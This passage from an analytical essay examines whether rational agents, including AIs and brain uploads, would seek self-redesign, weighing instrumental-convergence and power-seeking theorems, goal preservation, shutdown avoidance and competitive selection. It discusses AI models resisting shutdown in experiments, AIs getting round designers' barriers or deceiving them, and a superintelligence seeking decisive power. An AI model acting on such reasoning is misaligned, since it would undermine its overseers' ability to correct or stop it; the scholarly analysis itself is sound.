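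Others in the discussion suspected that the argument applies only to agents that consider just the next step. Southan replied that it does not depend on how far ahead an agent looks. He claimed only that it would not be irrational for agents to drop their goals, not that they would do so. He also agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

One reader thought the real disagreement was about what it means to have a goal. If a goal is only an intention, like a plan to see a film on Friday, people can drop it without being irrational. If it is also a desire that something should happen, the agent already has a reason to prevent its own change of mind. Southan agreed that this was the place to look for a challenge to the argument. The proof about realistic agents shows how an agent behaves if it judges the future by its present goals. It does not settle the matter,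 because Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires an agent to care about failures that occur after it no longer has the goal.

Their view helps explain why Gandhi's refusal seems so obviously right. Gandhi thinks killing is wrong, and Southan allows that this belief might give Gandhi a moral reason to refuse the pill. The instrumental convergence thesis cannot rely on that reason, because it is supposed to apply to agents with no moral beliefs. Someone whose goal is to eat cake whenever a friend offers it would less obviously be making a mistake if she gave up that goal.

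An agent also usually has more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies equally to keeping a goal. The astronomer might reasonably accept an upgrade that removed her wish to learn the piano if it gave her a much better chance of understanding galaxies.

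If Southan and colleagues are right, accepting an upgrade that might change an agent's goals is not irrational merely because the old goals might suffer. This would remove one of the main obstacles to the argument for redesign. Agents might still tend to keep their goals for other reasons, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds a bias towards preserving desires.

But the argument would also lose some of its force, because it relies on an agent's goals to give the agent a reason to seek better senses or a faster mind. If the astronomer could give up her interest in galaxies without being irrational, she would not have to choose a difficult operation to pursue it. Southan and colleagues' view would therefore make it easier to permit a redesign but harder to predict that an agent would seek one.

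## From having a reason to pursuing it strongly

Suppose the astronomer is sure that she would survive a redesign, would not miss her body and would still care about galaxies afterwards. Even so, she might have better things to do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail.

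Gallow uses this example to separate two claims that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis conflates. The first is that an agent would benefit from *having* more resources, better technology or a sharper mind. The second is that it would be rational for the agent to *pursue* them, given the downsides, the chance of failure and its other options. Only the second claim predicts behaviour, and it does not follow from the first. Gallow thinks people conflate the two when they say that an advanced AI "will be incentivised" to gain something, because they show that having it would be useful and then assume that the AI will pursue it.

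Some people reply that the costs would be trivial for a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, for instance, might count every minute away from its calculations as a loss. His answer is weaker for the chance of failure, because a more capable agent fails less often whatever it wants.

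### How much risk an agent would accept

We can use net instrumental value, *N*, to tell whether redesign beats an agent's best alternative, but not to compare how strongly different agents would pursue it, because each agent measures success on its own scale. We can't tell, for example, whether 30 points to the astronomer are worth more than 30 points to a composer. We can instead compare the risks they would accept, since an agent with a stronger reason to do something will accept a larger chance of failure.

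Let *S* be what the agent expects to achieve if the redesign succeeds, *F* what it expects if the redesign fails, and *A* what it expects from its best alternative. The highest risk of failure it should accept is then

*r* = (*S* − *A*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

The numerator is *N* for a redesign that is certain to work, and the denominator is everything at stake in the operation. With the astronomer's earlier figures, the limit for the same redesign is 37.5 percent (30 ÷ 80) if she would otherwise stay as she is, and 6.25 percent (5 ÷ 80) if she could join the telescope team.

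The same method works for drawbacks other than risk. If a safe redesign meant years of recovery, and each year lost her 2 points, she should accept up to 15 years for a gain of 30 points. If the telescope team were her alternative, she should accept only two and a half years.

### Bounded and unbounded goals

An agent can fully or almost fully achieve a *bounded goal*, so extra power soon adds very little. An *unbounded goal* always leaves more to achieve. The kind of goal an agent has can matter more than how good the redesign is.

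Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If speed didn't matter and the AI were already 99 percent sure of getting the milk, a redesign could raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point. It should then refuse any redesign with more than a 1 percent risk of failure, even one that would make it a thousand times more intelligent. The need for speed strengthens the case against redesign, because you would have to wait for your milk while the AI improved itself.

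At the other extreme, suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and values every digit equally. A successful redesign would let it calculate a million times as many digits, while a failed one would leave it with none. Attempting a redesign with only a two-in-a-million chance of success would double the AI's expected total, so it should go ahead even though it would almost certainly fail. It should refuse only if the chance of success were below one in a million.

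Most human projects fall in between. Suppose an ecologist wants to record how a forest recovers from a fire over 50 years. Working alone in her present body, she has a 60 percent chance of completing the record, and a successful redesign would raise this to 90 percent. She should accept up to a one-third risk that the redesign fails. If a younger colleague agrees to take over when she retires, so that the project has an 80 percent chance without any redesign, her limit falls to 11 percent. Forty years later, with most of the work done, she might have a 90 percent chance without a redesign and 95 percent with a successful one. She should accept a risk of only about 5 percent at that point.

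| Agent | Expects without redesign | Expects after a successful redesign | Highest acceptable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fetching milk | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Ecologist after 40 years | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Ecologist with a successor | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| Ecologist working alone | 60% | 90% | 33% |
| AI calculating pi | 1 unit | 1 million units | 99.9999% |

Small changes to the case greatly reduce the acceptable risk in the last row, so an unbounded goal does not always lead to strong pursuit. If the AI values later digits less than earlier ones, its present output might already give it half of all the value it could ever get from digits. Calculating more digits could then at most double that value, so the AI should accept a risk of no more than 50 percent. A goal that calls for unlimited *amounts* of something therefore produces extreme risk-taking only if the *value* of those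 amounts is also unlimited.

The pi calculator might also be able to build an ordinary computer that calculated 900,000 times as many digits. It should then accept a risk of at most 10 percent to redesign itself, much as the astronomer has less reason to want infrared eyes when she has a camera. A patient AI would also have a strong reason to wait if the operation was likely to become safer, even if it would gamble when the only other option was to stay as it was forever.

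### An agent with random desires

These examples depend on goals chosen to illustrate a point. Gallow asks what an agent would do if nobody knew anything about its desires. He calls the agent Sia and represents its desires with a function that gives each possible world, or complete way for things to turn out, a number for how well it would satisfy them. He then draws the numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

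- Before the draw, no world has a higher expected number than any other.
- A number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the number for one world gives no information about the number for another.

In the decisions that matter most to Gallow, each world includes a record of the choices that led to it. Sia can therefore care about whether it redesigned itself as well as what happened afterwards. For example, if Sia would rather not interrupt its calculations, the model includes that preference.

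Gallow's basic result is that when Sia chooses between two options and has no further decisions to make, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If the options are to redesign itself or stay as it is, the chance that it prefers redesign is exactly 50 percent. This is true even if redesign would make it richer, cleverer and longer-lived, because it is just as likely to want the world in which it is none of those things.

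With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow now assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world, and he proves that Sia is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. An option that leads to one definite world is worth that world's number, which may be very high or very low. An option that could lead to many worlds is worth an average of their numbers, which tends to fall in the middle, so it is seldom the best option available or the worst.

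Suppose Sia can keep its present body, move to a standard new one, or try an experimental redesign with four equally likely outcomes. If the first two options each have only one possible outcome, Sia has about a 36 percent chance of preferring each of them and a 28 percent chance of preferring the experiment. This bias against the experiment is modest, and Gallow proves that it has a limit. In a decision with *n* options, each has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent when there are three.

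He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. One is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If all five are equally likely to be its favourite, the first has only a one-in-five chance, so Sia will probably wait.

The other bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. It could keep its desires and take *a*, keep them and take *b*, or change them and take *a*. If each result is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it has a two-in-three chance of keeping its desires. Changing them would rule out taking *b*, which might be what it wants most.

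### What the biases mean for redesign

Two of Gallow's three biases, the one against leaving things to chance and the one towards keeping desires, count against a risky self-redesign. An operation that might kill the agent, change its goals or leave it with unfamiliar abilities leaves more to chance than staying the same. Gallow points out that even a successful improvement in intelligence does this, because the agent cannot tell in advance which choices it will make once it is cleverer. The bias towards keeping desires adds to the caution, described in the previous section, of agents that judge the future by their present goals.

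The bias towards having more choices is more favourable to the argument. A longer life, a second body or an extra sense could all give Sia more decisions to make. But Gallow warns that this is not a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make Sia more likely to play, because more of its possible futures follow from playing.

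Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, which are four of Bostrom's five categories. The case for redesign depends on the first three listed here. Gallow confirms only the fifth category, keeping one's goals, which makes redesign less attractive.

He also points out that a bias toward an option need not make that option likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be slightly more likely to improve its senses than to learn a particular dance and still be unlikely to do either.

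### Whether random desires are a fair test

Real agents do not get their desires at random. Gallow mentions but sets aside two such objections: that an intelligent machine might have no desires at all, and that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. An upload would inherit a particular person's desires, which evolution and a lifetime of experience have shaped.

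In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses the term "designer neutrality" for ignoring the decisions an AI's designers are likely to make. People want to know what an AI will do given those decisions, and a model that ignores them can show at most that designers should make some. Thorstad directs this objection at theorems that predict power-seeking, but it applies equally to Gallow's scepticism. If real agents' goals are not random, then the indifference to resources of an agent with random goals is weak evidence that a real agent would be indifferent.

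Gallow's third condition causes a more specific problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) declines to assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, because ignorance about an agent's goals does not clearly justify that assumption. For example, if the astronomer likes a future in which she has studied ten early galaxies, she will probably like one in which she has studied eleven. In Gallow's model, knowing that Sia likes the first future would give us no evidence about whether she likes the second.

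Resources, speed and time are useful largely because they let an agent get more of something it already wants. If having more of a thing is no better on average than having less, they can help only by giving the agent more options. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources may therefore come from how he samples desires.

Gallow's defenders can reasonably reply that the instrumental argument is supposed to apply almost whatever an agent wants, and that Bostrom warns against assuming artificial minds have familiar goals. Someone who rejects the assumption that desires are random has to say which desires to expect instead. The conclusion then covers only agents with goals of that kind, such as wanting more knowledge or more paperclips. It might well be true of most agents that anyone builds, but it would no longer cover almost every possible goal.

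### Theorems that favour resources and power

Other authors have tried to prove that agents with many different goals *would* seek resources or power. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent can use resources to act in each region, and its actions may consume resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

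More resources never hurt this agent, because they can only add to what it is able to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns the resources it uses and produces something extra, such as building solar panels that later return the energy used to make them. An agent that does not care what happens in a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the resources gained would improve another region it does care about, every best plan involves taking resources from the first region, through that cheap lunch or a better plan. Another theorem shows that an agent that cares about the region only up to some limit *c* will still take the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

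The agent's present body could be one of these regions. Suppose an AI could turn the metal and batteries in its human-like body into a computer worth 10 units to its other goals, and that dismantling the body would yield at least as many resources as it used. If the body's condition matters to the AI by at most 3 units, every best plan takes resources from the body. If it could matter by as much as 12, the theorem does not apply, and the AI may prefer to stay as it is. This resembles the calculation about bodily wants in the section on premise 5, with *c* in place of the runner's love of running.

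The result depends on actions that reliably return at least the resources they use. Each action in this model has a known effect, so an operation cannot go wrong or leave the agent with different goals. The theorem shows what an agent would do with a safe and worthwhile redesign, but premise 7 is in doubt mainly because a real redesign might be neither safe nor worthwhile. Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, and compares the agent's attitude to a region it does not care about with his own attitude to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He adds that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the regions they want it to leave alone.

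*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between states, with a *reward function* that gives each state a number. The paper counts how many reward functions would make a given action the best one, and measures a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Three states give 3/4 and four give 4/5. Each extra option raises the expected reward, but by less than the last: 1/6, then 1/12, then 1/20. An agent with a hundred options would gain almost nothing from one more.

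The main argument swaps rewards between outcomes. Suppose an agent can let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and settle in either of two others. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the other states makes staying on best. Staying on is best in four of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments with this kind of symmetry, most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown in one toy environment from half to three-quarters.

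Turner and colleagues' result favours redesign more than Blackwell's theorem about sources of information did. By Blackwell's standard, an agent with infrared-only eyes is not better informed than one with ordinary eyes, because it can't see visible light. Turner and colleagues count options without requiring that the old ones be kept, so a redesign that removed ten options and added a hundred similar ones would look attractive for most reward functions.

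That conclusion relies on treating a goal and its swapped versions as equally relevant. But the runner wants to race on human legs, and an imaginary person's opposite preferences give her no reason to want a robot body. The result also concerns how many goals favour an action, not how strongly they favour it. In the version that compares sets of final states, the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so a temporary loss makes no difference, even if it is a century of painful recovery. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent always acts optimally, and expect that further work would be needed to extend their theory to systems that learn.

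### Redesign rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin thinks the whole discussion leaves out half of a comparison. Like most philosophers, he holds that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. He then asks what "promotes" means.

Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. One action *rather than* another promotes a goal when the goal is more likely to succeed with the first than with the second. Sharadin rejects doing nothing as the baseline for every comparison, using the example of Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton. Artie will get the job if he does nothing, but the department will reject him if he even asks about his application. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more likely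 than doing nothing does.

Bostrom's claim about resources then divides into several claims. Gathering an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents will face that choice. Choosing between an extreme and a moderate amount is more realistic, and for many goals the extra resources would not help. Sharadin gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, for which a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar.

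The same test is useful for redesign. Redesigning oneself would help with nearly every long project if the alternative were dying next year, but with far fewer if the alternative were hiring an assistant, borrowing a telescope or waiting for a safer operation. People who control an agent's circumstances can also change its alternatives. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income would remove the choice between extreme wealth and nothing. Similarly, the makers of an AI with a human-like body could give it a radio link to better instruments, so it no longer had to choose between surgery and poor eyesight.

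Sharadin's result depends on there being plenty of goals, like buying a stick of gum, for which moderate resources are enough. An agent can nearly always find some use for more resources, as Bostrom's paperclip maker did when it kept checking its 32 paperclips. A million dollars would make buying the gum very slightly more likely, since the buyer could pay someone to open the shop if it were closed. But a gain that small would rarely be worth the effort of becoming a millionaire. Sharadin says in a footnote that convergent reasons to gather extreme resources are probably very weak even if they exist. His argument is much weaker for unbounded goals, because an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones.

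### Different goals favour different improvements

Tarsney finds more truth in the idea of convergence. He defines an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about. A lottery is a set of chances, such as a 70 percent chance of one outcome and a 30 percent chance of another. If a new position lets the agent bring about every lottery it could before and some others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the new position extends the agent's range in every direction, almost any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer it.

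Tarsney concludes that any such agent would run at least *some* risk to reach a position that extended its range in every direction. Gallow had objected that such definitions make the value of power trivial, just as free birthday candles are trivially worth having. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary, but the willingness to take risks is a real prediction. He does not say how large the risk could be, because that depends on the agent's goals. For the AI fetching milk, it might be a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

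Survival fits this definition fairly well, since a living agent could usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, for the reasons Good gave. A redesign fits only if the new agent could still do everything the old one could. Adding a sense that can be switched off might qualify, but destructive uploading would not, because the upload could never again swim in a lake with its original body. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve giving something up, and that his strongest results will therefore seldom apply exactly.

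He also proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals would choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The agent could either rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one-in-three chance, or raise one outcome's chance to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

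- An *easy-to-please* agent is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth. Ruling out the bad one makes success certain, while boosting a good one leaves a one-in-six chance of disaster.
- A *hard-to-please* agent wants one outcome and has no use for the others. Boosting it gives a one-in-two chance of success, while ruling out something else gives only one in three.

Redesigns differ in a similar way. Backups and repair mainly protect an agent from its worst outcomes, while a faster or more inventive mind mainly improves its chance of the best ones. The founder of the famine charity might be satisfied with any future in which people eat, and so want the backups. The astronomer might regard every future without an answer as a failure, and so want the faster mind. Both have reason to seek a redesign, but they would choose different ones, and each might refuse to take much risk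 for the other's choice.

### Goals that hold one another back

All the calculations so far treat success as a single number. That is fine if the number includes everything the agent cares about, but arguments for convergence often consider one goal at a time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

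Thorstad therefore distinguishes three claims about power, which resemble the distinctions between reason, action and strength at the start of the argument. The first is that power raises an agent's chance of achieving a goal. The second is that agents are likely to pursue power, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He argues that each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and that people often offer evidence for the first as if it supported the third.

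Thorstad assumes that agents will have several goals and that some of these will weigh heavily against extreme measures. This is true of most people and would be true of a faithful upload. If the astronomer's new body needed electricity that a hospital depended on, she would have to weigh her interest in galaxies against her concern for the patients. Thorstad expects advanced AI to resemble people in this respect, because systems that learn from a vast range of human writing also learn a good deal about morality. But a system can understand a moral reason without caring about it, and his argument does not rule out extreme measures by an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi.

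In experiments, some AI models kept working after a warning that their next step would shut them down. Clearer instructions removed most of this resistance, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cautions against generalising from a few artificial tasks to very different situations.

### The first superintelligence

In Bostrom's special case, an agent with a nearly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would have a very strong incentive to improve itself. If it succeeded, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the long-term future as it wished. Like the AI calculating pi, it could achieve vastly more after improving itself than before.

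Tarsney's analysis explains why the usual doubts have less force here. He defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any lottery over outcomes that another position would offer, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power disappears. An easy-to-please agent could use this power to rule out what it dreads, and a hard-to-please agent could use it to get the one thing it wants. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to be tempted by it, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much to pursue it.

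Sharadin's question about the alternative also has a clear answer in this case, because extreme power serves an unbounded goal better than moderate power does. Thorstad's point still applies, since an agent that also cared about other people might not want to rule over them. The improvement might also change the agent's goals. A superintelligence that worked against its creator's original aims would do far more damage than an ordinary agent would, so the agent would risk its largest possible loss in pursuing the gain from extreme power.

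This special case supports greater intelligence and control much more than it supports a new body. An AI that could direct laboratories, factories and telescopes from inside a human-like body would already get most of what it wanted from them. It would have little reason to replace the body for better eyesight, though it might still do so because the body was fragile or slow.

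## Further goals and the effect of competition

An agent that decides on a redesign gains further goals, because it still has to carry the redesign out. Suppose the astronomer chooses to upload at a clinic where the operation succeeds 70 percent of the time. If success takes her 80 percent of the way to her goal and failure takes her nowhere, her expected progress is 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent. By studying brain emulation first, she could help the clinic avoid mistakes and raise its success rate to 90 percent, which would raise her expected progress to 72 percent. She therefore has a reason to want knowledge of her own brain, and she should give up as much as 16 percentage points of expected progress to get it.

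If a second clinic already succeeds 88 percent of the time, she can expect 70.4 points there without studying anything. Raising that rate to 90 percent would add only 1.6 points. An agent's other secondary goals likewise matter when they make the redesign much more likely to work and the agent can't get the same help elsewhere with less effort.

### What the agent would want next

Knowing how it works is most useful to an agent when it edits its own mind, because it has to know which parts to leave alone. It needs much less of this knowledge for a change that doesn't depend on how its mind works, such as a move to faster chips, or when it can consult an expert it trusts. An AI may have trouble finding a trusted expert, because the people who know most about its design are its makers, who may not want it to change.

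More memory or speed requires hardware and energy. Bostrom adds that spare resources could go toward backups and defences. But an agent that can't efficiently gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may find them not worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken them all. The amount an agent needs also depends on technology. In his article on uploads in Extropy (1994), Hanson calculated that an upload running on molecular-scale machinery could live in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall. It would move about 260 times faster than a person and use about 16 watts, less than a human brain does. Such an upload would have little reason to want its own power station, and even one that used far more power could rent a computer.

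An agent about to edit itself has an obvious reason to store a copy first, but thieves can steal that copy. Hanson imagines pirates stealing one copy of an upload and forcing millions of duplicates to work as slaves in hidden places. He expects some uploads to prefer a physical body with a skull that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in. An agent that cannot keep its backups safe might sensibly make very few.

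An upload that rents its computer has reason to want control over its own maintenance if the owner might raise the price, go out of business or tamper with its mind. However, dialysis patients also depend on machines they don't own, and few of them want to run a hospital, because they can rely on the law and go elsewhere if they need to. An upload with an enforceable contract and a choice of hosts could do the same, which would leave it more time for its other goals.

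Finally, the agent needs permission if someone could stop it or punish it afterwards. It can often ask for it. Cavil's makers might agree to give him a gamma-ray detector. If they refused, he could accept their decision, bargain with them or look for a way round them. Omohundro's prediction that an AI would try to overcome its designers' barriers is most plausible when the agent has much to gain, no legitimate way to get it and little to fear from being caught.

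### Three ways to predict an agent's motives

Whether Cavil would bargain or deceive depends on what else he wants, and his intelligence does not reveal that. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He nevertheless thinks people can predict a good deal about an agent's motives, in three ways:

1. **From its designers.** If they are skilled enough to give an agent a stable goal of their choosing, it will pursue that goal.
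2. **From the human it was copied from.** An accurate upload may inherit that person's motives, and may keep some of them even after it becomes superintelligent.
3. **From convergent reasons.** An observer can expect an agent to have convergent instrumental goals without knowing what it ultimately wants.

For an AI, the first method works only if the designers gave it the goals they intended. Suppose engineers tried to build a nursing robot that cares about one patient's comfort. If they succeeded, the robot will turn down a new body that would frighten her. If they failed, an observer has to rely on convergent reasons, which suggest that the robot will want to keep functioning but don't show why. Bostrom warns that these reasons are also not enough to predict its actions, since a superintelligence might pursue a familiar instrumental goal by a method nobody had thought of.

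The human original is the best guide to an upload's goals. The engineers who copied the astronomer's brain did not choose her goals and may not know how her brain stores them. If she was honest and patient, the natural first guess is that her upload will be too. An augmented human is even easier to predict, because she keeps her brain and her friends can see whether she changes. Her device is a partial exception, since its manufacturer could design it to nudge her towards the company's own products. She also has convergent reasons, though people often fail to act on such reasons.

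Bostrom urges caution about inherited motives, which copying, long use or enhancement could corrupt. A flawed copy might suffer from phantom motivation, and Hanson expects models that get details such as hormones wrong to go mad or attempt suicide. He suggests that even a perfect copy might go mad in some unknown way or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, which could pass quickly for a fast upload. As for enhancement, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most experimental changes to an emulated brain to leave it impaired or mentally ill.

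### Human-derived minds as a route to safe superintelligence

These risks matter because some researchers hope to make superintelligence safe by starting from a human mind. Nobody knows how to write human values into a program, but a copy of a person would already have them.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 forum post, makes a strong version of this case. Its author thinks a typical upload would care at least a little about the person it came from, and that for some people the two could want almost exactly the same things. He or she doubts that any other method could produce a smarter agent with goals so close to a particular person's. If nobody can scan a brain well enough, the author would train a program to imitate someone, using recordings of her brain activity. At first the program could use recordings from just before each choice, which would almost reveal what she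 chose. Researchers would then supply older and older recordings, until the program had to work out what she would choose. They could run the finished copy faster than a person and have it work on the remaining safety problems.

The author concedes that an upload would tend to drift away from the original person unless it kept studying her. One reader replied that their own values had changed in ten years and that a much faster copy would soon diverge. The author answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they hold afterward.

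The reader's answer is stronger, because an upload could make a hundred small edits to itself, approve each by the values it had at the time, and end up with goals that would have horrified the original person. Nothing guarantees that the edits would stop at a good point.

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, is more worried about upgrades. He expects at least minor improvements to be possible, though large ones may prove very hard. He points out that an upload can have human desires without caring about other people's, so even a faithful upload could be dangerous. Someone who uploaded early and reached an IQ of 1,000 would still be helpless against a ruthless upload with an IQ of 10,000. He concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that people should first build an AI they can trust to police the uploads.

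A reader of the 2025 post likewise objected that a perfect copy of an amoral executive would still be amoral. The post's author would upload at least ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together against the others. Societies already restrain dangerous people this way, but those people are not a thousand times more capable than the people around them.

Shulman describes a way to limit drift in an upload's values. Psychologists could test the upload's loyalties exhaustively and save a copy of it. Its operators would then run duplicates of that copy for short periods, deleting and replacing each one before its values had time to change. Every duplicate would have to accept its own deletion, and none could learn from long experience. The tests would also be a poor guide to an enhanced version, since it would no longer be the mind the psychologists had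 examined.

Starting from a human still has an advantage, because people know far more about human character than about the motives of a newly designed AI. They could choose someone with a long record of kindness and good judgement. But all that evidence comes from people who think at ordinary speed and live among equals. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, Eon's fly cannot form memories, so it offers no evidence about how experience would change an upload's values.

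### The right to change one's body

A person's wish to redesign herself might deserve respect even if others doubt it is wise. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Max More may have coined the term *morphological freedom* in 1993 for the ability to change one's body at will through technologies such as surgery, genetic engineering and uploading. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, argues that people have a right to change their bodies in this way.

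Sandberg derives the right to change one's body from the rights to live and to seek happiness. People disagree about what happiness is, so they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways. That freedom means little to people if someone else controls their bodies, so they must also have a right to their own bodies. Together, these rights imply a right to change one's body. This is a negative right, so others must not stop someone from getting green skin, for example, but they do not have to help or pay for it.

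The right to morphological freedom also protects people who want to stay as they are, which Sandberg considers perhaps the most compelling argument for it. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom regard their disability as part of who they are. If society recognises morphological freedom, the official cannot easily justify forcing them to accept treatment.

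On this view, the astronomer only has to want infrared eyes, not show that they are the best way to study galaxies. But Sandberg limits his case to informed, consenting adults, and he sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, the changes most likely to violate premise 6, as a difficult special case. His argument also leaves open which artificial minds would have the right. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Letting an AI rewrite itself could produce a system that threatens humanity, but forbidding it might mistreat an AI that deserves moral consideration.

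The New Atlantis criticises morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg reports a more specific objection from Dale Carrico, who argues that consent is only meaningful if people have trustworthy information and enough security to refuse, for example through a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Sandberg replies that this is largely the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about how to share resources, not a disagreement about what morphological freedom is.

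That reply underestimates the problem. Suppose an upload can pay for its computer only if it gives up sleep. Nobody has forced it, in Sandberg's sense, but its choice is hardly free. Left to themselves, people might change less than critics fear. Sandberg cites a survey in which 35 to 54 percent of students were willing to enhance abilities such as memory, reflexes and mathematics, but only 13 percent would enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness. Most wanted to be better at things while remaining the same person, which competition could make difficult.

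### How a willing minority could become the majority

Redesigned minds could become the majority even if hardly anyone wanted a redesign. Bostrom observes that the Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, but the looms spread anyway.

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend her the money to buy a brain and body for a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living. Most uploads might refuse, but the few who accept can keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest level that any of them will work for. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Hanson later developed this scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than about a thousand humans.

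A redesign that makes an upload more productive would spread in the same way. Suppose uploads with a simulated need for sleep and meals can work 14 hours a day, and those without one can work all 24. Competition drives wages down until 14 hours' pay just covers a day's computing. Uploads that sleep and eat then have nothing left over, while the others have ten hours' pay to spare, which covers five-sevenths of the cost of running a copy. If wages fall any further, the uploads that sleep and eat can't pay for their own computing unless they have other income.

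Suppose that 10,000 out of a million uploads, or 1 percent, accept this redesign. They and their copies increase by 50 percent every year, while the other 990,000 neither multiply nor change their minds. After 10 years there are about 577,000 redesigned uploads, 37 percent of the total. After 20 years there are about 33 million, or 97 percent, although nobody else has accepted the redesign.

More generally, if the redesigned group grows *g* times as fast as the rest each year, its share after *t* years is

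share = *g*^*t* ÷ (*g*^*t* + 99)

| Yearly growth relative to the rest (*g*) | Share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 462 |
| 1.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 54% | 48 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 2 | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |

A small advantage takes centuries to matter, but a large one could transform the population within a decade. If there were only enough hardware for a million uploads, the shares would be the same, but the original kind would also shrink in number. With *g* at 1.5, only about 29,000 of the original kind would still be running after 20 years.

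Selection would also act on beliefs and desires. Hanson expects it to favour uploads who regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party, because they would make risky copies that others would refuse to make. A population might therefore come to believe premise 4 whether or not it was true. Selection could similarly make premise 5 true of most uploads. Szabo thought an upload that spent too much computing power on simulated glands and old sexual fantasies might go bankrupt and end up in an archive. Koene (2011) also argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that competition requires a thinking being, above all, to have a consistent system of rewards directed at survival.

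Shulman expects competition to produce *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such a group could run a fresh copy of its most alert member for each short task and then delete it. He estimates this might multiply productivity severalfold. That advantage would pressure rivals to try riskier changes, even ones that might cause insanity or alter their values.

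### What the selection argument assumes

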